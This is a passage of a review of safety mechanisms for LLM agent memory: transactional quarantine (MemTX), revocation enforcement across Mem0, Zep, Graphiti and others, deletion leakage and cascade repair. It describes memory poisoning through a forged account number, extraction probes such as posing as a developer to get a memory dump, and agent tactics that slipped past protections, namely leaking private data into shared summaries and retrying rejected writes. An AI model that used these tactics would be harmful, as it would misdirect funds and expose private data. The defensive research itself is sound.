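| Superseded | A record that a newer value has replaced |
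| Revoked | A record that is permanently invalid |

The agent writes its drafts inside a transaction, a group of operations that starts from a snapshot of the memory visible at that moment. When the agent tries to commit a draft, MemTX runs four checks in order:

1. **Evidence:** the writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority weight of at least 0.9, as users and highly trusted tools do.
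2. **Validity:** the current time must fall within the record's validity period.
3. **Conflict:** the software looks for a different value for the same property, such as another account for the same supplier. Values for separate periods can coexist. If a rival value entered memory after the snapshot, the draft fails as out of date. Otherwise, the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to a user for review. This check also blocks drafts that depend on revoked records or copy private information to a wider audience.
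4. **Dependencies:** no ancestor of the draft may be awaiting revocation.

Drafts that fail go into quarantine with a reason attached. Drafts that pass become committed, or action-safe if the developer's software has declared that the transaction has outside effects. The agent can't make or change that declaration.

A separate gate runs before any irreversible tool call, such as a refund or an email. Its weaker form blocks the call while any draft outside the transaction's snapshot, including the agent's own, is still tentative. For transactions with outside effects, the stronger form also requires at least one action-safe record in the snapshot, though that record doesn't have to concern the action.

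When someone retracts a record, MemTX follows parent links to the items derived from it and handles each by type. It revokes beliefs and quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies until the agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It records that reversible actions need to be undone and logs irreversible ones as leaked effects.

### The account number in the pipeline

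Suppose the agent drafts a record with the account number from W, and the operator has given web pages a low authority weight. If the agent's confidence is 0.5, the draft fails the evidence check and goes into quarantine. By default, the agent can't see it there, so it can't use the number in S. If the agent's confidence is 0.6, the draft passes, although the evidence for the number is the same.

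The number also passes the validity check if its validity period includes today. The conflict check depends on what is already in memory. If the company's supplier register lists a different account, the draft fails because the register has more authority. If another web page with the same authority lists a different account, the draft goes to a user for review. But if this is a new supplier with no account on record, nothing conflicts with the number. It has no suspect ancestors either, so MemTX commits it.

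The weaker gate would then allow payment A once the agent had no drafts outstanding. The strictest setting offers more protection because it shows the agent only action-safe records, which wouldn't include a number the agent had committed in an ordinary transaction. However, the agent could reread W and commit the number inside the payment transaction. The number would then become action-safe after the same four checks, with no new evidence about the account.

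MemTX therefore needs an additional rule for this case, such as quarantining every new bank account from an outside source until finance confirms it. An authority gate like PPMF's could also block the payment.

If finance later revokes the number, MemTX quarantines S, and the agent can rebuild S without the number from the user's message U. MemTX has no separate type for procedures or cached answers, so what happens to P and C depends on how the developer classified them. MemTX logs payment A as a leaked effect, and someone has to recover the money.

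### How well MemTX works

Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases covering six problems: false tool results, late out-of-date writes, reading another agent's drafts, conflicting facts, leaks of private information and incomplete retractions. Each problem has ten traps and five controls. The controls contain legitimate tasks, so a system that blocks everything fails them. In one trap, an agent tries to publish a loan applicant's risk score to an outside partner, although the score depends on private bank records.

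The MemTX paper compares its system with eight alternatives, including its own versions of five published systems. It also includes a harder set of 56 cases that combine several problems. The agent succeeds on a case only if it ends with the right beliefs, takes every required action and no forbidden one, makes the necessary retractions and respects the permissions.

| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Best alternative, 90 cases | MemTX, 56 harder cases | Best alternative, 56 harder cases |
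|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

The difference on the 90 cases with GPT-5.5 was not statistically significant. In a separate test, the researchers decided 24 refund requests using the beliefs that each system had committed. MemTX led to no harmful refunds with any model, while the alternatives led to harm in 12.5–50% of requests.

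A program also examined 5,530,160 possible states of MemTX and found no violation of the rules for the action gate or for retracting descendants. The search covered up to four records, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps, with only two record types and two risk levels. An earlier check had found a bug that left some descendants active after a transaction failed. The search did not test whether the rules would catch a false account number.

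The main limitation is that Li and colleagues designed both MemTX and its tests. The test cases fit the problems that MemTX addresses, and it is unclear how often those problems occur in ordinary use. The main results with language models also cover only the weaker form of the action gate.

Most of the measured benefit came from the conflict check, including its permission rules, and from retracting descendants. Removing the evidence, validity or dependency check made no difference to task success in the scripted tests. These checks may matter in other situations, but the results don't show that all four are necessary.

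Two tactics also got around the protections. Some agents copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source, and every system failed all of these cases with every model. In other cases, MemTX rejected an out-of-date write, but the agent retried it in a new transaction. The new transaction's snapshot included the newer value, so the old one no longer counted as late and could take precedence if its source had more authority.

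### Forgetful agents and extra work

The main objection to quarantine is that it makes agents forget useful things and leaves people to sort through the held items. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured this drawback on ordinary conversations with no attacks. Every block in such a test is a false alarm, so the false quarantine rate is the number of items a defence blocks divided by the number it judges.

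A model that checked each message before storage blocked 9 of 2,250 (0.4%), the same three messages in each of three runs. Another check, which judged memories at retrieval, dropped 2.2% of them. Because the agent retrieved ten memories per question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a blind review of 50 dropped memories, the reviewer found a reason in the content to drop only two.

These errors had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the agent's answers, although the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points. The two checks increased token use by 1.5% and 3%. Neither a filter for suspicious phrases nor a check on each message's source blocked anything, but the source check couldn't have, because every message counted as coming from the user.

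Other defences can reduce task success much more. Bhowmik cites a test on AgentDojo in which false alarms from a prompt-injection detector reduced GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69% to 41.5%. In MemTX, the strictest setting made the agent fail 13–17 more of the 56 harder cases when the store had no action-safe records yet. Once the existing records counted as action-safe, four of the five models performed about as well as before. A new store may therefore need a period of review before an agent can work normally under strict rules.

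Forgetting is at least easier to notice than a false memory. When Aegis excluded all the relevant evidence in Karunanidhi's test, the agent said it couldn't answer in 96.2% of its responses. Karunanidhi had told it to say so when evidence was missing, and an agent without that instruction might guess.

These token counts and accuracy figures don't include the time people spend on reviews. At a false quarantine rate of 0.4%, an agent that handles 10,000 messages a day would hold about 40 harmless ones. If each took three minutes to review, people would spend two hours a day on them.

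Operators can reduce this work by quarantining only claims that could cause serious harm and letting the agent use other unverified content in answers, but not as grounds for action. A phone call to verify each new supplier account is worthwhile because it could prevent a misdirected payment, but checking a user's preferred date format the same way would take more effort than correcting the occasional error. Operators can also quarantine individual claims instead of whole summaries, so that the agent keeps the payment schedule from U while finance checks the account number.

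## Withdrawn records that agents still use

Suppose the account number on web page W is genuine. Finance phones the supplier, confirms the number and approves it for payments, so a reviewer releases it from quarantine. On 1 June the supplier moves to another bank. The old number still has a complete provenance record and a real endorsement, but a payment to it would no longer reach the supplier.

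The old number can be retired in several ways:

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supersession | A newer record replaces an older one on the same subject | The agent stores the new account number, which applies from 1 June |
| Revocation | Someone declares a record invalid, with or without a replacement | Finance learns that the old account has closed but doesn't yet have the new number |
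| Deletion | The store removes the record | An operator erases the old number |

A superseded record can still be right about the past. May's payment, for example, went to the correct account. But if finance had revoked the number because W was a forgery, May's payment would need investigating too, so it helps to store the reason for a revocation and the date from which it applies.

Currency is the question of whether a record is in force now, and it is separate from provenance. A record r is in force at time t if

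start(r) ≤ t < end(r)

and nobody has revoked it by then. A record's signature and origin label stay the same when it goes out of force, so the software has to check again whenever the agent reads the record, which Shen and colleagues call a check of retrieval-time validity.

### Five memory systems and nine old policies

Many memory systems use soft revocation, in which an update marks the old fact invalid but leaves it in the store. Shen and colleagues tested whether five systems respect that mark: Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee. Graphiti stores dated facts as a network, and Zep uses the same engine. Cognee turns documents into a searchable network of facts.

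Eight of the nine scenarios pair an old company policy that allows something harmful with a current policy that forbids it. One old policy, for instance, allowed personal data to go to outside vendors. The ninth uses an old stored instruction to grant access. In five of the nine, the system prompt also forbids the harmful action and the store holds two irrelevant facts.

The researchers added the policies to memory in one of two ways. With direct insertion, they wrote both records in the system's own format, including an expiry mark if the system supported one. With indirect insertion, they supplied ordinary text stating that one policy had replaced the other, and the system had to detect the change from that text. Zep allows only indirect insertion, because its interface can't write a fact that is already revoked.

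An agent then received an ordinary question on the subject with the retrieved records, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Each of nine models ran every scenario ten times, giving 810 trials for each system and defence.

The systems failed in three ways:

| Failure | Where it occurred | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The system never recorded the revocation | Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 with indirect insertion, in all nine scenarios | The store held both policies, with no mark on the old one |
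| The system recorded the revocation but hid it from the application | Zep, which recorded it in six of the nine scenarios | The application had no status to filter on |
| The application could see the revocation, but retrieval didn't enforce it | Graphiti by default, and Mem0 after the researchers changed a setting | The agent received both policies, with nothing to show which was current |

Graphiti also missed the change in five of the nine scenarios with indirect insertion, so one system can fail in more than one way.

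The researchers could measure the third failure through to the agent's action. With direct insertion, Graphiti and the altered Mem0 returned the old policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). They never took it in 2,430 comparison trials where the old policy was not in the context window.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the old policies ranked first because their wording was more absolute, such as "must be blocked" where a new policy had "are monitored". The researchers wrote the policies themselves, so a company's real rules might rank differently. But the order may matter little when the agent retrieves ten records and both the old and new policies are among them.

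They also compared several defences on the same two configurations:

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction in the prompt to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| An output filter that blocks actions in conflict with current policy | 18.1% |
| A store-level filter that retrieves only records not marked revoked | 0% |

The instruction had little effect because the model couldn't identify which policy to disregard. The output filter worked better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a filter in ordinary use wouldn't have.

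### How far the result extends

Of the four systems in Shen and colleagues' study that accept direct insertion, only Graphiti exposed the old policy by default. Cognee and LangMem had removed it, and Mem0 ships with a filter that hides expired records. With the filter on, the directly marked policies led to no unsafe actions in 810 trials. When the researchers changed one setting to expose the policies, agents took the unsafe action in 341 of 810 trials. These results qualify the abstract's claim that no system enforces revocation by default.

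The claim holds for indirect insertion, where Mem0's filter had no marks to act on. Indirect insertion is probably more common, since an agent is more likely to learn of a new policy from an email or conversation than from a correctly formatted database entry.

The 43.1% also depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Agents took the unsafe action in 81% of trials when the system prompt had no rule against it and in 12.9% when it had one. A single scenario, about deleting backups after a suspected breach, accounted for 83 of the 116 unsafe actions in the group with a rule. Its prompt rule was the only one with an exception, and its old policy was written to take precedence. The two groups also had different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much a prompt rule helps.

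Every model took unsafe actions in some trials, from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in the test, did so in a third of its trials. Capability had no clear effect on the rate.

### A guard between the store and the agent

A store-level filter needs a mark the application can see. For systems without one, Shen and colleagues built a guard that inspects retrieved records before the agent reads them. It first withholds any record the store reports as revoked, then looks for records that contradict each other and withholds the older of each pair.

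To find such pairs, the guard compares W(x) and W(y), the sets of content words in two records:

overlap(x, y) = |W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|).

Two records conflict if their overlap is at least 0.45 and they show one of three signs of disagreement: words with opposite meanings, numbers with none in common, or a different count of negative words such as "not". For example, "The supplier's account is 40017" and "The supplier's account is 52290" each have three content words, if the number counts as a word. They share two, so the overlap is 0.67. Because the numbers differ, the guard withholds the older record.

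The same test can hide a current record when both records are current. For example, a supplier might have a euro account and a dollar account, each with a short record, and the two records might share half their words but contain different numbers. The guard would then hide the one the agent stored first.

With direct insertion the guard matched the store-level filter, with no unsafe actions in 1,620 trials. This was to be expected, because it reads the same marks. Indirect insertion tested it properly:

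| System, with indirect insertion | Unsafe actions without the guard (of 810) | With the guard (of 810) |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, two configurations | 5 and 24, with the store-level filter | 0 and 0 |
| Zep | 364 | 315 |
| Graphiti | 81 | 83 |
| Cognee | 44 | 53 |

On Zep, the guard caught only 4 of 14 revoked records. Zep splits a policy into several facts and revokes only some of them, and the returned text doesn't show which. Across all configurations with indirect insertion, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records. The guard seems useful as a second layer, but a poor substitute for a store that records revocations properly.

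An early version did much worse. When it couldn't determine which of two conflicting records was older, it relied on their order in the search results, which reflects relevance, not age. On a store that exposed no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the old one, and the share of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. The present version keeps both records in such cases and reports the conflict to the application.

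### Decisions that outlast the policy

Suppose an agent approves a software release under a revoked rule and then saves a note of its decision. The new note is not marked as revoked, so a filter for revoked records lets it through.

Shen and colleagues tested this with Graphiti. For each of 356 runs in which an agent had taken the unsafe action, they stored the agent's decision as an explicit record. New agents then worked on related tasks with the store-level filter on, and took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs in the first round and 83.1% in the third, although the filter had reduced the rate to zero in the main test.

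The rates were much lower, between 7.5% and 12.8%, when decisions went through Graphiti's ordinary ingestion. Graphiti stored only 43 of 358 decisions that way and marked 21 of those as superseded. The higher figures therefore apply to applications that deliberately save their agents' decisions.

A second agent that reads the same store is a weak check on the first. In another test, a reviewing agent answered its own question about what the policy required, without seeing the first agent's proposal. It chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs in which the first agent had done so. The rate was 81.7% even when the first agent saved nothing, because the reviewer's question also retrieved the old policy. When the filter was applied to every agent's reads, no agent acted unsafely in 810 runs.

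The researchers also gave agents mock tools, including a command line and a way to send data out. Agents called a dangerous tool in 17.2% of 360 runs. A guardrail that refused dangerous commands didn't change that rate, because the old policy permitted actions that the guardrail didn't classify as dangerous. The store-level filter reduced the rate to 2.2%.

### Why keep a revoked record at all

Deleting every record as soon as it goes out of force would prevent these failures, but it would also remove evidence that auditors need. An auditor who asks in December why the agent paid the old account in May needs the record that was in force in May, because without it a proper payment looks like an error. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a former policy can be relevant to a historical audit and still be unfit to guide today's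 task.

A revocation can also be mistaken or fraudulent. If someone posing as the supplier persuades finance that the account has changed, finance will want the old number back once it discovers the deception. Finance can reinstate the number if the store kept it, but will have to find it again if the store deleted it.

An agent might still retrieve any withdrawn record that is kept, and changing a single setting in Mem0 was enough to make that happen. The application must exclude records marked as withdrawn from the results of every query by every agent. Keeping a record is also hard to justify when it contains personal information that someone has asked the company to erase. Ding and colleagues point out that nothing can be erased from a strictly unchangeable ledger, and they found no work that settles whether the erasure request or the ledger's permanence should take priority.

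Keeping revoked business rules and account details seems better than deleting them, provided that ordinary retrieval leaves them out and only a separate historical query returns them. If a person wants private information gone, the store has to delete the content. It may keep a note that a deletion took place, as long as the note doesn't reveal what was deleted.

### What remains after a deletion

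Deleting a record doesn't delete what the agent has written from it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which a model produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversation turns. The database may also leave the text of a deleted row in unused parts of its files, and backups keep it too. Version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. An agent's search wouldn't normally reach these copies, so they matter mainly for privacy and because a later restore could bring the record back.

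Derived memories are a more immediate problem, since the agent does search them. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in users' messages, let a model summarise the conversations, and then deleted the codes in various ways. They then tried to extract each code by asking for it directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as a developer who wanted a memory dump.

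| What the system deleted, when memory held key-fact summaries | Codes still recoverable, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| The code in the original messages only | 21% |
| The code in the messages and in the summaries | 0% |

The first two rows are the same because most summaries had already dropped the code, and deleting it from the messages did not change the summaries that kept it. With GPT-4o-mini, recovery was similar, at 22%, after deletion from the messages alone. Recovery fell to zero whether the system rewrote the summaries from cleaned text, removed the affected parts or replaced the code with a redaction mark.

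That zero applies to exact copies of random codes in 50 test conversations. A real deletion request is more likely to concern something like an illness or a debt, which a summary can express in other words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a search for the exact string would miss such rewording.

An agent may also be able to work out a deleted fact from what is left. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret and then deleted the original record with matched agents that had never seen it. In the main test, which used the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single question recovered the secret about two-thirds of the time from the exposed agents and never from the others. The researchers then removed every complete copy, leaving only separate parts and a public rule for combining them. Three families of small models rebuilt the exact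 secret in 62–99% of cases. The researchers had set up the memories to contain those parts, so the rates show what an agent can do with such remains, not how often a real store contains them.

*MemCut* (2026) tested deletion and cleanup on several kinds of derived fact, including relation chains, in which the answer depends on linking one record to another. For example, one record might name a person's employer and another the employer's city, which together reveal where the person works. After cleanup, relation chains were the most recoverable kind in 12 of 16 configurations, probably because the records in a chain don't share the wording of the deletion request, so a similarity search for things to delete can miss them.

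Ding and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues' *The Unlearning Mirage* (2026), which found that supposedly forgotten information resurfaced when a question used another name for the subject or required several steps of reasoning. Unlearning attempts to remove knowledge from a trained model's weights, so this result applies more directly to fine-tuned adapters than to a store of text. Similarly, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing one fact from a chain often leaves the rest intact, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can use related knowledge to infer a fact that appears to be gone.

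### Testing whether a deletion worked

These results favour a broader definition of deletion than removing a row. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines it, for conversations with a model, as removing the matching content and every message derived from it. Lin and colleagues instead define success by what someone can still recover. For each deletion target X, they require

Pr[Expose(q, F(M)) = 1] ≤ ε,

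where M is the memory before the deletion, F(M) is the memory after it, q is a question drawn from a stated set of probes, and Expose equals 1 if the answer reveals X. The tester fixes the limit ε in advance and states which parts of the system the claim covers.

The tester also has to show that the probes could recover X before the deletion, because otherwise a clean result may only mean that the probes were poor. To show with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 independent probes without a single leak. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of probe used. A test that asks directly for the old account number doesn't show whether the agent would reveal it to someone who asks where last May's payment went.

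## Carrying a correction through to everything derived

Suppose finance discovers that the account number on web page W is wrong and corrects the stored copy of W. Summary S, procedure P and cached answer C still contain the old number. When the next payment is due, the agent retrieves P, not W, and sends the money to the old account. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cascade update problem, in which changing one record requires repairing everything derived from it. The change may be a deletion, a correction or a migration, in which a tool's interface changes but stored procedures still call it the old way.

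Finance marked only W as revoked, so a filter for revoked records doesn't stop P. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent acts on records like P in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*. In their simulated histories, an agent checks software, research and manufacturing items before publishing them, and stores each verdict. An item passes only if everything it depends on passes, so a software library fails if the key that signs it fails. Many sessions later, a user mentions that a key is no longer valid, without naming the libraries signed with it.

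When the agent kept its memory as separate facts, it published 62% of the items that had failed because of a dependency. The rate was 55% for items one step from the failure and 71% for items three or more steps away. Every old verdict had been true when the agent stored it. In 657 cases, the agent relied on an outdated pass with nothing about the failed ancestor in its context window, and it published the item in 645 of them. A more careful model could have caught these cases only by running the check again, because the prompt would have been the same if the key had still been valid.

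Deleting a hostile record has the same weakness. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), *SkillJack*, a study of attacks through agents' skills, found that 80% of such attacks still worked after the researchers deleted the poisoned records.

### Older answers from logic and databases

Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system records the reasons for each belief and uses them to trace the consequences of a change. In the running example, it would record that W and the user's message U together justify S, and that S justifies P and C. If someone withdraws W, the system marks S as unsupported, then P and C.

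De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-Based TMS*, divided the work between a problem solver, which draws the inferences, and a truth maintenance system, which records them. For each conclusion, his version stores the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The entry for P would be {W, U}. Finance could then ask what follows if W is right and what follows if it is wrong, without editing the store in between.

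Databases use a similar method, called incremental view maintenance, to update materialised views. A materialised view is the stored result of a query, such as a table of each supplier's total payments. If a clerk corrects one invoice, the database updates that supplier's total without recomputing the others. Some systems recompute a result only when someone needs it. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) cites Adapton, which marks affected results as "dirty" until then.

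These methods assume that each dependency is known exactly and that repeating a derivation gives the right result. Both assumptions often fail for an agent's memory, because its derivation graph contains estimated edges and the language model that rewrites S may make mistakes.

### When a language model does the deriving

*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models repeat a derivation after something has changed. It uses a year of generated emails, calendar entries and other records for each of several fictional people. An agent derived 48 items from each person's records. Most were facts it could read from a record, such as a contact's employer, but six required a calculation using the person's own definition. For example, "important contacts" might mean everyone with whom the person had at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

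The researchers then revised records, deleted them or changed a definition. For the items whose correct value changed, accuracy afterwards is

(1 − m)r + ma,

where m is the share of changes that the memory missed, r is the accuracy of the items it derived again, and a is the accuracy of the items it didn't. Compared with missing every change, noticing every change therefore adds r − a, which may be nothing.

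That happened with the small model Qwen3.5-9B after a definition changed. A memory system that never detected changes was correct on about 7.5% of the affected definition items. One that detected nearly all changes and used the model to generate new values was correct on about 6.7%. When ordinary code computed the new values, accuracy was 100%.

All four open-weight models in the study had this problem. After a new derivation, each got at most 25% of the changed definition items right, compared with at least 91% for exact recomputation. Exact recomputation used the same rules as the answer key, so its score is an upper limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% right when it saw every relevant record, but only 50% when it saw a selection of about 6,000 tokens. Reading every relevant record took up to 44,357 tokens for a single item, and it didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, which got 7.1% right.

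A remedy that needs fewer resources is to have the model write a short program from the definition and run it on the stored records. After the records were revised, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on changed definition items by 57 percentage points, while exact recomputation raised it by 83 points.

When a model could read a fact from a record, three of the four models did about as well as exact recomputation. Replacing one account number in S is this kind of task. If S also gave the total paid to the supplier this year, the agent would do better to calculate that total with a program than to ask a model to rewrite the sentence.

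### Finding and withdrawing the cascade

MemoRepair, built by Zhao and colleagues, combines dependency tracing with checks on the repaired items. It links items with two kinds of edge. An influence edge means the agent used the first item to produce the second. A semantic edge means only that the two are related, and helps with retrieval. For example, a note about the supplier's opening hours might have a semantic edge to W, but correcting the account number shouldn't affect the note.

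When a record changes, MemoRepair follows the influence edges outwards to find the whole cascade, which here is W, S, P and C. It withdraws all four items from use before it repairs anything.

If the software repaired items one at a time while the agent kept working, the agent could act on a mixture of old and new information. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that a request that arrives during maintenance may read a revised fact beside an older summary or plan. The agent might find the new account number in W and still follow the old P. In tests, MemoRepair took about half as long (0.52 times) without the withdrawal step, but every affected item stayed available to the agent throughout the repair. The step prevented this for all affected items, even when two corrections overlapped or when copies of the store lost contact with each other and later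 rejoined. Repairs took 1.86 times as long when corrections overlapped and 1.12 times as long when copies lost contact.

Withdrawing everything reachable can remove items that are still correct. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) presents StateGraph, a system meant to be more selective. For each possible dependency, a model judges whether the later item would still hold if the earlier one failed. If it would not, StateGraph treats the dependency as strict and invalidates the later item unless it has other support. If the earlier item only contributed to the later one, StateGraph marks the later one as uncertain.

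The researchers wrote 50 test cases and scored systems by F1, which penalises both missed items and wrongly flagged ones. StateGraph beat their version of a rival system, CUPMem, by 6.9 points on items one step from the change and by 26 points on items three or more steps away. The test is small, and the researchers also designed StateGraph. Narrowing the cascade also adds a risk, because P stays in use if a model wrongly classifies it as independent of W.

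### Choosing a way to repair each item

MemoRepair next determines what it may use for the repair. After a deletion, it may use only items outside the cascade, such as U. After a correction, it may also use the replacement record, so here it may use U and the corrected W. After a migration, it may use the items outside the cascade and the tool's new interface.

It then assigns each descendant one of four treatments:

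| Treatment | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | The software can replay the original steps exactly | A stored currency conversion |
| Regenerate | A summary, skill or procedure still has enough valid support for a rewrite | S, from U and the corrected W |
| Repair the weights | The item is a trained model component, and provenance shows which training data to forget and which to keep | An adapter trained on old payment notes |
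| Remove | None of the others is possible | A summary of a page that someone has deleted |

P is a procedure, so MemoRepair would regenerate it, but the agent can't write a new P from S until it has a new S. S is therefore a prerequisite of P, and likewise of C. MemoRepair records these prerequisites separately from the influence edges. If it can't repair one of an item's prerequisites, the item has to stay out of use as well.

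### Deciding which repairs are worth making

Repairs cost computing time, and a cascade may contain items that nobody will need again. MemoRepair therefore gives each item i a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ. It sets xᵢ to 1 if it repairs the item and 0 if it doesn't, and chooses the combination that maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ,

where λ (lambda) is the amount of value that one unit of cost must justify. The choice must satisfy xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever j is a prerequisite of i, so P can't return without S. An item that MemoRepair can't repair has xᵢ fixed at 0.

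Suppose λ is 0.5, and the three items have these values and costs:

| Item | Value | Cost | Value minus 0.5 × cost | Prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 4 | −1 | None |
| P | 4 | 2 | +3 | S |
| C | 1 | 4 | −1 | S |

Judged alone, S isn't worth repairing. P is, but it needs S. The prerequisite rule leaves five possible choices:

| Items repaired | Net value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| S | −1 |
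| S and P | +2 |
| S and C | −2 |
| S, P and C | +1 |

The best choice is to repair S and P and leave C withdrawn. The next time someone asks about the supplier, the agent will have to compose a new answer instead of reusing C. Repairing C would also be worthwhile if λ were below 0.25, and no repair would be worthwhile if λ were above about 0.83.

A program can compare all the choices when there are three items, but 40 items have more than a trillion subsets. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a minimum cut, a standard technique for networks of pipes with limited capacity.

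The network has a source, a sink and a node for each item. A pipe runs from the source to each item with a positive net value, with capacity equal to that value. A pipe runs from each item with a negative net value to the sink, with capacity equal to the loss. Another pipe, too large to be worth cutting, runs from each item to each of its prerequisites. In the example, a pipe of capacity 3 runs from the source to P, a pipe of capacity 1 runs from each of S and C to the sink, and very large pipes run from P and C to S.

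A cut divides the nodes into a source side and a sink side. Its size is the total capacity of the pipes that run from the source side to the sink side. Let the items on the source side be the ones to repair. The cut then severs a source pipe for every worthwhile item left out, and a sink pipe for every loss-making item taken in. So

size of cut = total of all positive net values − net value of the items repaired.

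The first term on the right is fixed, at 3 in the example, so the smallest cut gives the largest net value. Repairing S and P cuts only the pipe from S to the sink, so the cut has size 1 and the net value is 3 − 1 = 2. Putting P on the source side and S on the sink side would cut a very large pipe, so the smallest cut never repairs an item without its prerequisites.

Standard algorithms find the smallest cut quickly even in large networks. The method works because the objective includes the resources repairs use, weighted by λ. If an operator instead set a fixed limit on those resources, the choice would become a kind of knapsack problem, which is much harder in general.

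MemoRepair's answer is exact only for the values and costs it is given. If an operator assigns too low a value to a procedure that the agent needs once a year, MemoRepair will leave that procedure withdrawn.

### Checking repairs before they return

MemoRepair makes the chosen repairs in order of dependency, so it rewrites S before P. Each new version must pass a test before the agent can use it. A recomputed item must match a replay of its original steps. A regenerated item must have the right format and still work on known tasks, and a procedure made of tool calls must also run properly in an isolated environment. If the new S fails its test, both S and P stay withdrawn.

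In the experiment, checking only the format passed 88.6% of the repairs that should have failed, and checking only the known tasks passed 29.8%. The full set of checks passed none of them, but Zhao and colleagues warn that a repair can pass every check and still be wrong in a situation they don't cover.

Failed repairs also need follow-up. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* proposes that each round of maintenance should cover the descendants of whatever has just changed and of anything that failed a check in an earlier round. Otherwise, a failed repair could be overlooked once the original correction was complete.

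### What MemoRepair achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on ToolBench, a set of tasks that involve calling software tools, and MemoryArena, a set of long tasks that depend on memory. They also ran six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and TierMem, each with its normal update and retrieval methods. After a change, 69.8–94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent in those six systems, compared with none in MemoRepair. In the six systems, 92.4–99.7% of later actions used invalid information.

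MemoRepair scored zero because it received a complete record of the influence edges and withdraws everything those edges reach. A policy of withdrawing the whole cascade and repairing nothing also scored zero. The comparison confirms that the six other systems have no function for withdrawing descendants, but it doesn't show how well MemoRepair would find descendants in an ordinary store.

The results on repair are more informative. In the table, a repair candidate is any descendant that MemoRepair didn't assign to removal, and a cost of 1 means attempting every repair that could be run.

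| Test | Candidates returned by attempting every repair | Candidates returned by MemoRepair | MemoRepair's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, migration | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, migration | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

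With λ set to 0.3, MemoRepair recovered more than 90% of what the exhaustive approach could, at 57–76% of the cost. It also beat a simpler rule that picked repairs by value-to-cost ratio. After corrections on ToolBench, for example, that rule returned 41.2% of candidates at a cost of 0.62.

But in every test, most candidates were never restored. Deletions on MemoryArena left the least material to restore them from, because many descendants needed the deleted record as an input. An operator who adopts this approach should expect the agent to lose much of what it had built on a bad record.

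### Whether withdrawal improves what agents do

Zhao and colleagues report a task score as well, but they calculate it from the state of the stored items, not from an agent's success at the task. If a task uses a set of affected items A, of which U have no validated replacement and L are still available in their old form, its score is

1 − (|U| + ½|L|)/|A|,

where the bars denote the number of items in each set. Suppose a task uses P and C, and MemoRepair has repaired only P. The score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Withdrawing both items and repairing neither gives 0, and leaving both old versions in use gives −0.5. Withdrawal therefore beats doing nothing by definition, whatever the agent would have done.

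The published scores also don't quite fit the formula. It implies that doing nothing should lose exactly 1.5 times as much as withdrawing everything, if both policies face the same tasks. The reported losses are 1.08 to 1.42 times as large, so the calculation must have included something the definition omits.

Tests of agents that had to act provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues used the publishing tests described earlier to evaluate Tether, a memory system that records the exact versions of the items each verdict is based on. When the agent retrieves a verdict, Tether searches the whole store for a failure among those items and the items they depend on. If it finds a failure or a newer version of any of these items, it presents the verdict as unsettled, and the agent can run the check again.

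With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on, down from 62%, and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Treating every stored verdict as unsettled after any failure was equally safe for these items but needed 32% more checks than Tether. The agent had the large advantage of a checking tool that always gave the right answer. For a bank account, the equivalent would be a confirmation service at the bank.

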